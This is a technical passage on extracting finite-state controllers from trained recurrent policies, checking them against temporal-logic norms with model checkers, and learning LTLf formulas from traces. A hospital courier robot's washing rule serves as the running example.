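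This controller is a Mealy machine, so its action depends on both the node and the observation. In a Moore machine, the action depends only on the node, which usually requires more nodes. The courier would need six: one each for loading, washing, entering and turning back, and two for driving on, because the robot may be clean or dirty when it drives on.

### Learning automata from string classifiers

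Early extraction methods divided each dimension of the hidden state into intervals and treated each box as a state of the automaton. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried this with only two intervals per dimension, which gave 2⁵⁰ boxes for their smallest networks. After 1,000 seconds, the method had not produced a complete automaton for any network, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

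Weiss and colleagues instead used L*, a learning algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. Their networks were classifiers that accept or reject strings of symbols, and the aim was to extract an automaton that gives the same answers. L* builds the automaton using two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a given string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every string and, if it doesn't, returns a counterexample.

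L* separates two histories when some continuation leads to different answers. For the courier, it would separate "waste room" from "waste room, wash station", because if "ward door" comes next, the robot turns back after the first history but enters after the second.

Membership queries are easy because they only require running the network. Equivalence queries are probably intractable, so Weiss and colleagues approximate them. They build a second automaton by dividing the space of hidden states into regions, and compare it with the one from L*. When the two automata classify a string differently, they run it through the network. If the L* automaton misclassified the string, L* receives it as a counterexample. If the regions were too coarse, a classifier splits one of them. The process ends when the two automata classify every string the same way, although both could still differ from the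 network.

This method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds from each network trained on the Tomita languages, seven small benchmark languages over two symbols. It also exposed errors that ordinary tests had missed. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses with perfect accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but L* soon revealed that it accepted "25.net". L* then produced a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and extraction ran out of time during the next refinement.

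Merrill and Tsilivis avoid equivalence queries by merging states. They first build a prefix tree, which has a node for each distinct beginning of a sample string. They then merge two nodes if the network gives the same output at both and its hidden states point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 1 − κ. For the courier, "waste room" and "waste room, corridor" start as separate nodes and should merge into *dirty*. Merging creates loops, which let the automaton handle strings longer than any in the sample. Finally, they reduce it to the smallest equivalent automaton.

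With κ = 0.01 and 300 sample strings, the algorithm recovered six of the Tomita languages exactly from networks with 100-dimensional hidden states, and averaged 99.6 per cent accuracy on the seventh. At κ = 0.5, however, it merged so many nodes for one language that the resulting automaton accepted only the empty string.

### Moore machines from Atari policies

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extracted machines from policies that had learned Atari games by reinforcement learning. Their method, quantized bottleneck insertion, has five steps:

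1. Run the trained policy and record its hidden states and the features that its network computes from each image.
2. Train two autoencoders, one on the hidden states and one on the features. An autoencoder compresses its input into a code and reconstructs the input from it. Here, each entry in the code must be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert the autoencoders into the policy, so that all memory and all observations pass through the codes. If the score drops, train the combined network to match the original's action probabilities.
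4. Run the combined network and list every code that occurs. Each memory code becomes a node and each feature code an observation symbol, and the recorded transitions form a Moore machine.
5. Minimise the machine by merging nodes that lead to the same behaviour and symbols that have the same effect.

A memory code with 64 entries has about 3 × 10³⁰ possible values, but a policy visits very few of them. With codes of 64 entries for memory and 400 for features, the results were:

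| Game | Score of network | Score of machine | Nodes before minimisation | Nodes after | Observation symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| *Freeway* | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Bowling* | 60 | 60 | 49 | 33 | 1 |
| *Boxing* | 100 | 100 | 2,621 | 14 | 119 |
| *Breakout* | 773 | 415 | 1,888 | 8 | 30 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,820 | 1,235 | 1,625 | 12 | 29 |

In artificial environments where Koul and colleagues knew the smallest correct machine, the method found it in 11 of 12 settings. The losses in *Breakout* and *Space Invaders* came from rare situations. In *Breakout*, a player must press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, but the extracted machine didn't, and the game timed out.

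The machines also seemed to show how each policy used its memory. In the *Pong* machine, each observation leads to the same node regardless of the previous node, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy needs no memory. The *Bowling* machine has only one observation symbol and therefore ignores the screen and plays a fixed sequence of actions.

Some of the same researchers later found such small machines hard to interpret. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2021), Danesh, Koul and colleagues show that minimisation merges nodes whenever this preserves the actions, even if the nodes represent unrelated game situations. They therefore started from the large machines and shortened them while keeping the decision points, the nodes where the next step depends on the observation. Only five of the 630 nodes in one *Bowling* machine were decision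 points.

Danesh and colleagues then tested whether the decisions mattered. They removed one branch at a time, sending the policy down the most frequent branch instead, and made the removal permanent if the score held up. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score. One *Pong* machine had chosen between three loops at the start of each round, based on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. Any rule extracted from that choice would have described the policy correctly, but the choice did not affect how well the policy played.

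*Pong* thus appears to need no memory in the first analysis and no observations in the second. Both findings can hold because these versions of the games were deterministic. If the same actions always produce the same frames, a frame reveals how much time has passed, and the time determines the frame. A machine extracted under these conditions can't show which events the policy responds to. That requires an environment that varies independently of elapsed time.

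Observations did matter in control tasks with random variation. The machine for CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole, shrank to four nodes with two meaningful decision points. It pushed left until the pole's velocity crossed a threshold and then pushed right. Machines for Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft must land softly, were much harder to simplify. Pruning reduced one of them only from 1,426 nodes to 1,387 and from 195 decision points to 184. In randomised Atari games, different runs passed through mostly different nodes. Danesh and colleagues suggest that either their quantisation was inadequate or the policies store many separate action sequences. If the policies do store many sequences, no small, faithful controller would exist.

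### Lexpop

Hudák and colleagues developed Lexpop to obtain controllers with guaranteed performance. It works on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which are MDPs where the agent receives an observation O(s) instead of the state s. Lexpop requires a complete model of the POMDP, with finitely many states and observations, but uses the model only for simulation and the final evaluation.

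The first step is to train a recurrent policy, with a 32-unit LSTM layer as its memory, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Training on 256 parallel simulations takes about 23 minutes. Hudák and colleagues also tried to train a network with discrete memory directly, but it explored poorly and learned much more slowly. Koul and colleagues had similar trouble with Atari. These difficulties are a practical reason to extract the controller after training.

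In the second step, Lexpop samples about a million time steps of the policy's behaviour and fits a controller to the observations and actions. It offers two methods for this, neither of which uses the hidden state.

Alergia, an older algorithm, builds a prefix tree and merges nodes whose recorded futures are statistically indistinguishable. It uses a χ² test to compare action frequencies, then estimates action and transition probabilities from the data. If the policy is equivalent to some finite controller, Alergia converges to that controller as the amount of data grows without bound.

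The other method, a self-interpretable network called SIG, trains a second recurrent network to predict the policy's actions. Between steps, this network's memory must pass through a layer with one entry per node, and the user chooses the number of nodes. The layer computes scores p for the possible next nodes and turns them into

y = softmax((p + g) / τ)

where softmax converts scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, g is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and τ is a temperature. At high temperatures, y spreads over several nodes and gradient-based training works well. As training lowers τ, y approaches a random choice of a single node. Afterwards, Lexpop feeds every combination of node and observation into the network and writes the resulting probabilities into δ and η.

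The third step evaluates the controller exactly. Pairing each state s with each node n gives a Markov chain, a process with fixed transition probabilities and no remaining choices:

T((s′, n′) | (s, n)) = η(n′ | n, z) Σₐ δ(a | n, z) T(s′ | s, a), with z = O(s)

The value of each pair is its expected immediate reward plus the average value of the pairs that follow it. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, computes these values from the model. If a hospital model had 10,000 states, the courier's two-node controller would produce a chain of at most 20,000 pairs. A recurrent network doesn't produce such a small chain, so its value has to be estimated from simulations.

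Hudák and colleagues compared Lexpop with SAYNT, a leading solver that uses the model itself to search for controllers, and gave each method about 30 minutes. The first four rows of the table give expected rewards and the last three give probabilities of reaching a target, so higher is better in every row. Each Lexpop figure is the average of the middle half of ten runs.

| Problem | States | Observations | SAYNT | Recurrent policy | Alergia controller | SIG controller |
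|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 22 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | 2,700 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | 2,200 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | 3,700 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 21,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 158,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
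| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 889 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The extracted controllers perform almost as well as the recurrent policies and outperform SAYNT on the five largest problems. Every SIG controller in the table has three nodes, and the Alergia controllers average between 4 and 20 nodes.

These results leave gaps for translation into norms. Hudák and colleagues had capped SIG at three nodes, so the number doesn't show how many distinctions the policies made. The table also compares values, but two controllers can earn the same reward while behaving differently. A small memory doesn't make a controller readable either. With three nodes and 158,000 observations, the evade-n17 controller has up to 474,000 table entries, and condensing them into rules would require a vocabulary of propositions.

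A second version of Lexpop searches for one controller that works across a family of POMDPs. It extracts a controller, finds the POMDP where that controller performs worst, adds that POMDP to the training set and repeats. On the largest family, with 400 POMDPs of up to 262,000 states, the average worst-case reward was −87 with SIG and −159 with Alergia. RFPG, the competing method, scored −2,114, but it required so much computation on this family that Hudák and colleagues had to restrict it to a single node.

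In these experiments, the gap between the policy and its extracted controller widened on the avoid-large family as the policy improved. To test whether the memory limit caused this, Hudák and colleagues removed the discrete layers from SIG and left the rest of its training unchanged. The modified network matched the policy, so the gap came from restricting the memory to at most ten nodes.

### From extracted controllers to proofs

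Storm's calculation is exact for the controller, but doesn't prove that the network behaves the same way. Papazov and colleagues studied this link between controller and network, using networks that learned algorithms by imitation. At each step, their networks read a symbol on an unlimited grid, write a symbol and move to a neighbouring cell. The training data were traces from hand-written programs for adding, multiplying and simulating Turing machines. The traces recorded what each program read, wrote and did, but not its internal state.

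The first extraction method, metric extraction, runs the trained network, records its hidden states, and connects any two within a distance ε. Each connected group becomes a node. If the same node and symbol lead to several nodes, the method merges those nodes. If a node would need two different actions for the same symbol, the method halves ε and starts again. Transitions that never occurred in the sample remain undefined.

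The second method uses networks whose weights are probabilities of moving from one node to another. Further training adds a growing penalty, 1 − Σpᵢ², which is zero only when one probability is 1 and the others are 0. Choosing the largest probability in each case then gives a complete controller.

After minimisation, the controllers for binary addition had 22 nodes with the first method and 17 with the second, compared with 11 in the original program. Those for the Turing machine simulator had 44 and 28, compared with 15. The networks had split single phases of the algorithm across several nodes. A policy might likewise split the condition *dirty* across several nodes, and a translator would then have to recognise that they represent the same condition.

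Papazov and colleagues proved that eight extracted controllers behave exactly like the original programs on every valid input. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs. Each proof assigns the controller's nodes to phases of the program and checks that every possible transition writes the same symbol, makes the same move and leads to a matching node. The first controller for binary addition required 50 such checks, which a computer program verified. Induction extends the result to runs of any length.

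For metric extraction, a proof about the extracted graph carries over to the network only if the graph is also stable, meaning that no additional run of the network would change it. Sampling can support this assumption but can't prove it. The graph for the Turing-machine simulator stopped changing after 23 of 100 sample runs. The graph for decimal multiplication was still changing shortly before run 1,870 of 2,000, so the evidence for its stability is much weaker.

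For the networks with probabilities, the condition is a limit on leakage. Ideally, the hidden state is 1 for the current node and 0 for all others, and ε now stands for the largest total deviation from this ideal in any run. Let μ be the smallest lead that a correct action has over its competitors in the ideal case, and let ρ be the largest rounding error in an action's score. Leakage can reduce the lead by at most ε, and rounding can reduce it by at most 2ρ. The network therefore always chooses the controller's action if

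ε + 2ρ < μ

The penalty reduced the unwanted probabilities to about 10⁻⁷, but the condition applies to entire runs. If an error of 10⁻⁷ were added at each step, the total would reach 1 after ten million steps, and multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes 15 million steps.

More testing would not settle the matter, because Papazov and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute, for every pair of such controllers, an input length up to which agreement guarantees agreement on all inputs. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops and is known to be undecidable. They also built incorrect addition and multiplication controllers that match the correct programs on all inputs of the lengths used in training but stop too early on longer ones. The theorem depends on the unlimited grid, so it does not rule out comparing two controllers exactly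 in a finite hospital.

### Where extraction breaks down

Continuous observations must be converted into discrete symbols before any of these tables can be built. Koul and colleagues learned the symbols along with the nodes and got 119 unnamed symbols for *Boxing*. A labelling function could provide named symbols instead, but if the policy also responds to something those symbols don't cover, such as a nurse standing at the door, the extracted controller will seem to act at random.

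L* requires consistent answers, so it has trouble with policies that really do act at random. Alergia and SIG can represent these policies, and SIG can also help distinguish real randomness from hidden memory. For the courier that arrives dirty half the time and always chooses correctly, SIG with one node can do no better than predict entry with probability 0.5, for an average prediction loss at the door of ln 2, or about 0.69. A second node can reduce this loss to zero, but it would make no difference if the policy entered at random with probability 0.5.

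Some recurrent networks can keep a count with no fixed limit. Weiss and colleagues trained networks to recognise balanced parentheses, which requires counting how many are still open. L* learned to handle one more level of nesting from each counterexample, and had reached eight levels after 400 seconds. Merrill and Tsilivis note that LSTMs can count in this way, while simple recurrent networks and GRUs, another common design, can't, and they suggest extracting automata with counters from LSTMs. A finite controller is still adequate if the environment limits the count. If a robot must return every key it borrows and can carry at most eight, nine nodes are enough to track how many it holds.

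Rare histories are probably the greatest danger for norms, because the sample may not contain them. If a trigger occurs in one shift out of 10,000, a sample of 1,000 shifts has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Koul and colleagues added random actions to their sample runs to increase variety, but extraction still went wrong on *Breakout*. Papazov and colleagues had to add 1,645 specially designed inputs to extract decimal multiplication. A missing transition is at least visible in their graphs. SIG, however, fills in every table entry, including those for combinations that never occurred, so an apparent rule for a dirty robot at the ward door could be the second network's guess.

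L* can query any history, however rare, but it may also query histories that the environment can't produce. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, address a similar problem without extracting a controller. They object that methods based on discretising the hidden state scale exponentially with its dimension. They instead fix an observation, such as the ward door, and measure how much of the hidden-state space is both reachable and leads to a forbidden action. Computing this exactly is #P-hard, so an efficient algorithm is very unlikely. They therefore train a classifier to recognise reachable hidden states and estimate the answer from samples, with a stated margin of error and confidence level. This could show how often a courier is liable to break a known norm, but it would not discover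 the norm.

### Transformer policies

Transformers, which underlie most language models, have no fixed-size hidden state. They process the stored history again at each step, and that history grows until it fills the context window. Bottleneck insertion and merging similar hidden states don't apply directly to transformers, because both methods require a memory vector that the network passes from step to step. Alergia and SIG require only observations and actions. Hudák and colleagues describe them as independent of the policy's architecture, but in their experiments they extracted controllers only from LSTM policies.

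A transformer policy with a finite set of observations and a limited window is still, in principle, a finite-state machine. With four possible observations and a window of 100 steps, it can distinguish up to 4¹⁰⁰ histories, or about 10⁶⁰. A small controller can replace it only if most of these histories lead to the same behaviour. Papazov and colleagues cite theoretical results that standard transformers are limited in tracking the state of arbitrary finite automata. The window also limits the policy's memory. If the courier robot visited the waste room 101 steps ago and nothing since then reveals it, the policy can no longer tell that the robot is dirty. A faithful controller would have to reproduce this forgetting with a chain of nodes that counts the steps since the visit.

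## From a controller to a temporal formula

An extracted controller is a table of actions, whereas a norm divides traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Translating the controller into a norm requires a model of the environment, because the same table produces different traces in different buildings.

### The traces a controller can produce

The first step is to pair each state of the environment with each memory node, as Hudák and colleagues do to compute a controller's value. Only the pairs that the agent can reach matter. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) uses the tool COOL-MC to find the states that a policy without memory can reach. The tool starts in the initial state, queries the policy for an action in every state it reaches, and adds only the states that action can lead to. The same procedure works on pairs. In the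 courier's case, (ward door, dirty) leads back to (corridor, dirty), so the pair (ward, dirty) never appears.

The second step replaces each pair with the propositions that are true in it. The labelling function needs the action as well as the place to assign *wash*, because a clean courier drives past the wash station without using it. This step also removes the names of the nodes. The traces contain *waste*, *wash* and *ward* but not the flag *dirty*, so a formula has to reconstruct that flag from the three events.

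The result is a finite automaton whose paths are the traces the agent can produce. It leaves out probabilities, so it can contain the same violating traces for a courier that enters the ward dirty once in a million visits as for one that often does.

### What LTLf can express

A set of traces is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the traces in it. De Giacomo and Vardi explain that LTLf can express only some regular sets, namely those that have a star-free expression. A star-free expression starts from conditions on single steps and combines them with "or", "followed by" and "not", but has no operator for unlimited repetition.

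The washing norm has such an expression. Assuming that the courier is in one place at a time, a trace violates the norm if it has the form

anything; *waste*; no *wash*; *ward*; anything

"No *wash*" can be written without repetition as "not (anything; *wash*; anything)", where "anything" is the negation of the empty set. The violating traces therefore form a star-free set, and so do the acceptable ones.

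Now suppose that the courier may enter the ward only after an even number of waste-room visits, where each step in the waste room counts as one visit. An automaton needs only three states to check this rule: even, odd and violated. LTLf nevertheless can't express it. Linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which De Giacomo and Vardi introduced, can. It adds formulas of the form [ρ]φ, where ρ is a regular expression. Such a formula is true if φ holds after every stretch of the trace that starts now and matches ρ. The rule becomes

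[ρ] ¬ward, with ρ = n; waste; n; (waste; n; waste; n)\* and n = (¬waste)\*

The star means "repeated any number of times", so ρ matches every beginning of a trace with an odd number of waste-room visits.

LDLf can express all regular sets, and this extra power does not make reasoning harder in the worst case. Smith and Vardi (2021) note in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that checking whether any trace satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete for both LDLf and LTLf. But few people would recognise the rule in the formula above, so a larger vocabulary is often the better solution. If the labelling function supplies a proposition *odd*, LTLf can express the rule as G(odd → ¬ward).

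### The test for counters

The two rules differ in whether their automata contain a counter. Wilke (1999), in *Classifying Discrete Temporal Properties*, defines a counter as a group of two or more states that an automaton cycles through when the same string of events repeats. A temporal-logic formula can express a regular set of traces exactly when the set's smallest deterministic automaton is counter-free.

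The automaton for the even-number rule has a counter because the event *waste* swaps the states "even" and "odd". In the automaton for the washing norm, *waste* always leads to "dirty" and *wash* always leads to "clean", so no string of events swaps the two states and the automaton has no counter.

A program can run this test by listing every function from states to states that a string can produce. An automaton with three states has at most 3³ = 27 such functions. The washing automaton has six, and none contains a cycle of two or more states. With 20 states the limit is 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, so listing them all soon becomes impractical.

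*On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert, 2022) gives a theorem that explains why counters are a problem. If the temporal operators in a formula are nested at most n deep, the formula has the same truth value on any two traces that differ only in whether they repeat some segment i or j times, as long as i and j both exceed n. A formula of depth 3 therefore has the same truth value for four waste-room visits followed by a ward visit as for five, although the even-number rule allows four and forbids five. Formulas with deeper nesting fail in the same way at larger numbers of visits.

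Policies can contain counters that have nothing to do with norms. Suppose the courier loads two parcels at a time and goes to its charger only when it has no parcels left. If the vocabulary includes *delivery* and *charger* but no proposition for loading, the traces show charging only after an even number of deliveries. LTLf cannot express this parity condition, so no LTLf formula describes the courier's behaviour exactly, even though LTLf can express its hygiene rule.

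### The length of an exact formula

Being counter-free guarantees that a formula exists, but not that it is short. For an automaton with n states and m input symbols, Wilke's construction gives a formula for finite traces of size

m · 2^(2^O(n log n))

For infinite traces, Boker and colleagues proved the first bound with a fixed number of exponentials. Their formulas have triple-exponential length, 2^(2^(2^O(n))), and double-exponential nesting depth.

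Boker and colleagues identify two difficulties. A formula has no state in which to store information about the past, as an automaton does, and the operators of LTL refer only to the present and future. Their method first splits the automaton into a cascade of simple components, each of which reads the current event and the states of all earlier components. Each input to a component either moves all its states to the same state or leaves them all unchanged. The washing automaton splits into two such components. The first is the *dirty* flag, and the second switches to "violated" if the courier is in the ward while the flag is "dirty".

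The method then writes formulas for getting from one combination of states to another while avoiding a third. It builds these formulas level by level and nests the formulas of one level inside each other to make those of the next, so the length roughly squares each time. For a cascade with k levels and at most k states per level, and with s possible events, the length is at most

(10s²k)^(4ᵏ)

times the length of the formulas inserted at the ends. The courier has two levels and four events (*waste*, *wash*, *ward* and none of these), so the bound is 320¹⁶, or about 10⁴⁰ symbols. The norm G(waste → (¬ward W wash)) has seven.

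These figures are upper bounds, and far smaller formulas may suffice. In 2022, Boker and colleagues knew of no lower bound above linear. Short formulas might therefore exist for every counter-free automaton, but no known construction is guaranteed to find them.

Operators for the past make the courier's case easier. The formula φ S ψ ("since") is true if ψ was true at some earlier instant and φ has been true at every instant after it, up to and including the present. The norm then becomes

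G(ward → ¬(¬wash S waste))

The part in the inner brackets is the *dirty* flag, so the formula has the same structure as the controller's memory. *The Σ-Chain Product* (Borelli, Bresolin and colleagues, 2026) generalises this idea. In a full cascade, the last component may need a separate transition for every combination of earlier states, so the description grows exponentially with the number of components. In a Σ-chain, each component reads only the current event and the state of the component immediately before it. The courier's two components form such a chain. The paper translates a chain of these simple components into a formula that uses only past operators and whose size is quadratic in the size of the chain. It remains open whether every counter-free automaton has an equivalent chain of this kind.

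### The strongest formula and the norm

An exact formula would not be a norm, even if it were readable. It would be the strongest formula true of the policy, meaning that every other true formula over the same vocabulary follows from it. De Giacomo and Vardi observe that LTLf can describe the runs of any transition system through conditions on the current state and the next. For the courier, these conditions would include that the corridor comes after the waste room, linen goes out before medicines, and the robot always parks at the same dock. The formula would also include the hygiene rule, but would not distinguish it from the conditions that come from the floor plan and the timetable.

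A norm rules out much less than the strongest formula for a controller. If each of ten steps is *waste*, *wash*, *ward* or none of these, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. The washing norm allows 450,000 of them, or 43 per cent, if we ignore the layout of the building. A courier that follows a fixed round produces only one sequence, so the strongest formula for that courier excludes the other 1,048,575, although nearly 450,000 of those would be equally hygienic.

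The strongest formula also leaves out part of what norms express. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that linear-time logics describe the runs that happen, so they can't express that an action is possible at a given moment. If a clean courier never enters the ward by the side door, its traces are the same whether or not it could have used that door.

Translation therefore has to discard most of what the product contains. The strongest formula implies very many weaker ones, from the washing norm down to the tautology G(ward → ward), and logic alone does not determine which to keep.

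### Checking a short formula

It is easier to work in the other direction: propose a short formula and check whether the policy satisfies it. A person can propose the candidate, or an algorithm can learn it from traces. The check, known as model checking, first translates the formula into an automaton. In the worst case this automaton is doubly exponential in the size of the formula, but *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) notes that it is often quite small in practice. According to De Giacomo and Vardi, any exponential growth in the computation needed for model checking comes from the formula, not the system. Short candidates therefore limit the computation, even for a large hospital.

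Running the automaton alongside the product of environment and controller turns the pairs into triples of state, memory node and automaton state. A hospital with 10,000 states, a two-node controller and the three-state washing automaton give at most 60,000 triples. The node and the automaton state may both be named "dirty", but the node is only what the controller has stored, whereas the automaton tracks what has happened. If the triple (ward door, node "clean", automaton "dirty") is reachable, the controller has failed to record a visit to the waste room and will enter the ward.

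Because the controller and the environment can both involve chance, the result is a probability. Suppose the extracted courier has a flaw and, when dirty, still enters the ward on 5 per cent of its arrivals at the door. In the corridor, a clean courier next makes a ward delivery with probability 0.5, visits the waste room with probability 0.4 or parks for the night with probability 0.1. A dirty courier goes to wash with probability 0.8 and to the ward door with probability 0.2. Let c and d be the probabilities of a violation later in the shift, starting in the corridor clean or dirty. Then

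c = 0.5c + 0.4d

d = 0.8c + 0.2(0.05 + 0.95d)

Parking adds nothing to c, because a parked courier can't violate the norm. The first equation gives c = 0.8d. Substituting this into the second gives 0.17d = 0.01, so d ≈ 0.059 and c ≈ 0.047. A courier that starts its shift clean therefore keeps the norm all night with probability 0.953.

COOL-MC leaves this calculation to Storm, the model checker that Lexpop also uses. Gross used COOL-MC and Storm to check small policy networks whose weights a language model had written without training. One requirement concerned a vehicle's fuel reserve and used the until operator. All six runs ended with a policy that satisfied it. In one run, the language model edited the weights to match a set of optimal actions more closely. This raised the agreement to 98.4 per cent but made the policy violate the requirement, and it took a round of feedback from the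 model checker to fix this. An extracted controller could likewise match its policy in nearly every state and still differ from it in whether it satisfies a norm.

### Checks on recurrent policies

Gross's policies have no memory, so COOL-MC can query the network directly in each state. With a recurrent policy, the chain would also have to include the hidden state. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) says that verifying such policies against temporal logic is hard in general, and recommends repeatedly extracting, verifying and refining a controller.

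Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, built such a loop. They extract a controller with a version of the bottleneck method of Koul and colleagues, combine it with a model of the environment, and compute the probability that the combined system satisfies an LTL formula. If the probability is too low, the model checker identifies the critical pairs of environment state and controller node. Nearly random actions in those pairs suggest that the network never learned what to do there, so Carr and colleagues retrain it on new examples that start from the critical states. If the actions are decisive but wrong, they give the controller more memory nodes.

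A small example in the paper shows the second case. Three states look identical to the agent, which must reach a target with probability at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always goes up succeeds with probability 1/3. Its choices at the critical pairs are deterministic, so the procedure adds a node. The new controller alternates between up and down and meets the requirement.

In larger tests, an agent had to avoid fixed and moving obstacles until it reached a target area. Carr and colleagues compared their extracted controllers with an earlier method in which a person designs the memory structure:

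| States | Nodes in extracted controller | Probability of success | Probability with hand-designed memory | Time for extraction method (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 160 |
| 625 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 312 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 2,561 |
| 160,000 | 9 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 8,173 |

PRISM-POMDP, a solver that works from the model without a neural network, reached 0.93 on the smallest problem and ran out of memory on the others.

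The probabilities in the table apply to the extracted controllers, not to the networks. This is enough for Carr and colleagues, who want a safe policy and can deploy the controller in place of the network, but a translator still needs to know whether the original policy follows the norm. The refinement loop retrains the network after a failed check to produce a policy that fits the formula better, whereas a translator needs to describe the policy as it was before retraining. If the courier breaks the washing norm in 5 per cent of shifts, the translation should include that figure.

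Most tools for verifying trained networks do not model the environment. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) distinguish step-wise methods, which check whether any input in a given region makes the network choose an unsafe action, from multi-step methods, which follow the agent and its environment over time. Step-wise methods are more mature, although exact checks are NP-hard. To check an LTL formula, multi-step methods build the product of the agent-environment system and an automaton for the formula. Marzari and colleagues consider this kind of formal verification intractable for high-dimensional environments or long horizons.

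Some temporal norms can be reduced to a step-wise check. If the courier's network receives the *dirty* flag as an input, the washing norm only requires that the network never choose "enter" at the ward door when the flag is 1. A step-wise tool can check this for every camera image in a specified region, without a model of the hospital. However, the flag must be correct. A recurrent courier has no such input. Its equivalent is a region of the hidden-state space, which someone has to locate before the tool can check the norm.

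## Learning temporal formulas from recorded behaviour

A model checker can test whether a policy satisfies a short formula, but someone has to propose the formula first. Passive learning automates that step. An algorithm receives a fixed set of traces, some accepted and some rejected, and searches for a formula that separates the two groups. It can't obtain more traces or query the policy.

### The smallest separating formula

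*LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem for finite traces. The input is a set P of accepted traces and a set N of rejected ones, and the goal is to find the smallest LTLf formula satisfied by every trace in P and by none in N. A formula's size is the number of nodes in its syntax tree, so F wash has size 2 and G(waste → ¬ward) has size 5. Without a preference for small formulas, an algorithm could return a formula that just lists the accepted traces.

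Here are three accepted and three rejected traces of the courier robot, each four steps long:

| Trace | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted 1 | waste | corridor | wash | ward |
| Accepted 2 | ward | waste | corridor | wash |
| Accepted 3 | waste | wash | corridor | ward |
| Rejected 1 | waste | corridor | ward | corridor |
| Rejected 2 | ward | waste | ward | corridor |
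| Rejected 3 | corridor | waste | corridor | ward |

The accepted traces all keep the washing norm, and the rejected ones all break it. A formula of size 1 describes only the first step, and none of the three propositions *waste*, *wash* and *ward* separates the sets there. The size-2 formula F wash separates them, because the robot washes at some point in every accepted trace and in no rejected one. F wash is the correct answer to the learning problem, but it isn't the norm. It permits a robot to enter the ward dirty and wash afterwards, and it rules out leaving the waste room and parking for the night without washing.

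Neider and Gavran introduced the classic way of finding such formulas in 2018. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, describe how it turns the search into a satisfiability (SAT) problem, the task of choosing values for true-or-false variables so that a list of constraints holds. For a fixed size n, the encoding uses these variables:

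- x(i, a) means that node i of the formula carries the symbol a, which is a proposition or an operator.
- l(i, j) and r(i, j) mean that node j is the left or right child of node i.
- y(i, t) means that the subformula starting at node i is true at step t of a trace. Every trace has its own copy of these variables.

Some constraints force the nodes to form a proper formula, for example by giving each node exactly one symbol. Others give the operators their meaning. The constraint for negation, at every step t, is

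(x(i, ¬) ∧ l(i, j)) → (y(i, t) ↔ ¬y(j, t))

The last constraints require the top node to be true at the first step of every accepted trace and false at the first step of every rejected one. The method starts at n = 1 and increases n by one until the solver finds a solution, so no smaller formula fits the traces. For the courier, the solver finds a solution at n = 2, with *wash* at node 1 and F at node 2. The six traces have 24 steps in total, so the two nodes require 48 y-variables.

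Two operators may share a child, so the nodes form a graph that is not necessarily a tree. If *wash* occurs three times in a formula, one node can represent all three.

### Hardness and scale

Fijalkow and Lagarde proved in 2021 that learning LTL formulas is NP-hard, so an algorithm that solves every case efficiently is very unlikely to exist. Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues note in *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) that the problem stays hard in very weak fragments of the logic, such as the one whose only operators are X and ∧. Formulas in this fragment list facts about particular steps, for example "wash at step 3 and ward at step 4". Each fact that holds in all accepted traces eliminates some of the rejected ones, and the learner must find a short list that eliminates them all. This closely resembles set cover, a standard NP-complete problem.

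Bathie and colleagues used that resemblance in a tool called BOLT, which works in two phases. It first enumerates LTLf formulas with all operators, from the smallest up to size 8, and for each formula stores one bit for every step of every trace. On the trace "waste, corridor, wash, ward", the proposition *wash* has the bits 0010. Shifting them left gives 0100 for X *wash*, and F *wash* has the bits 1110. If a new formula has the same bits as an earlier one on all traces, BOLT discards it.

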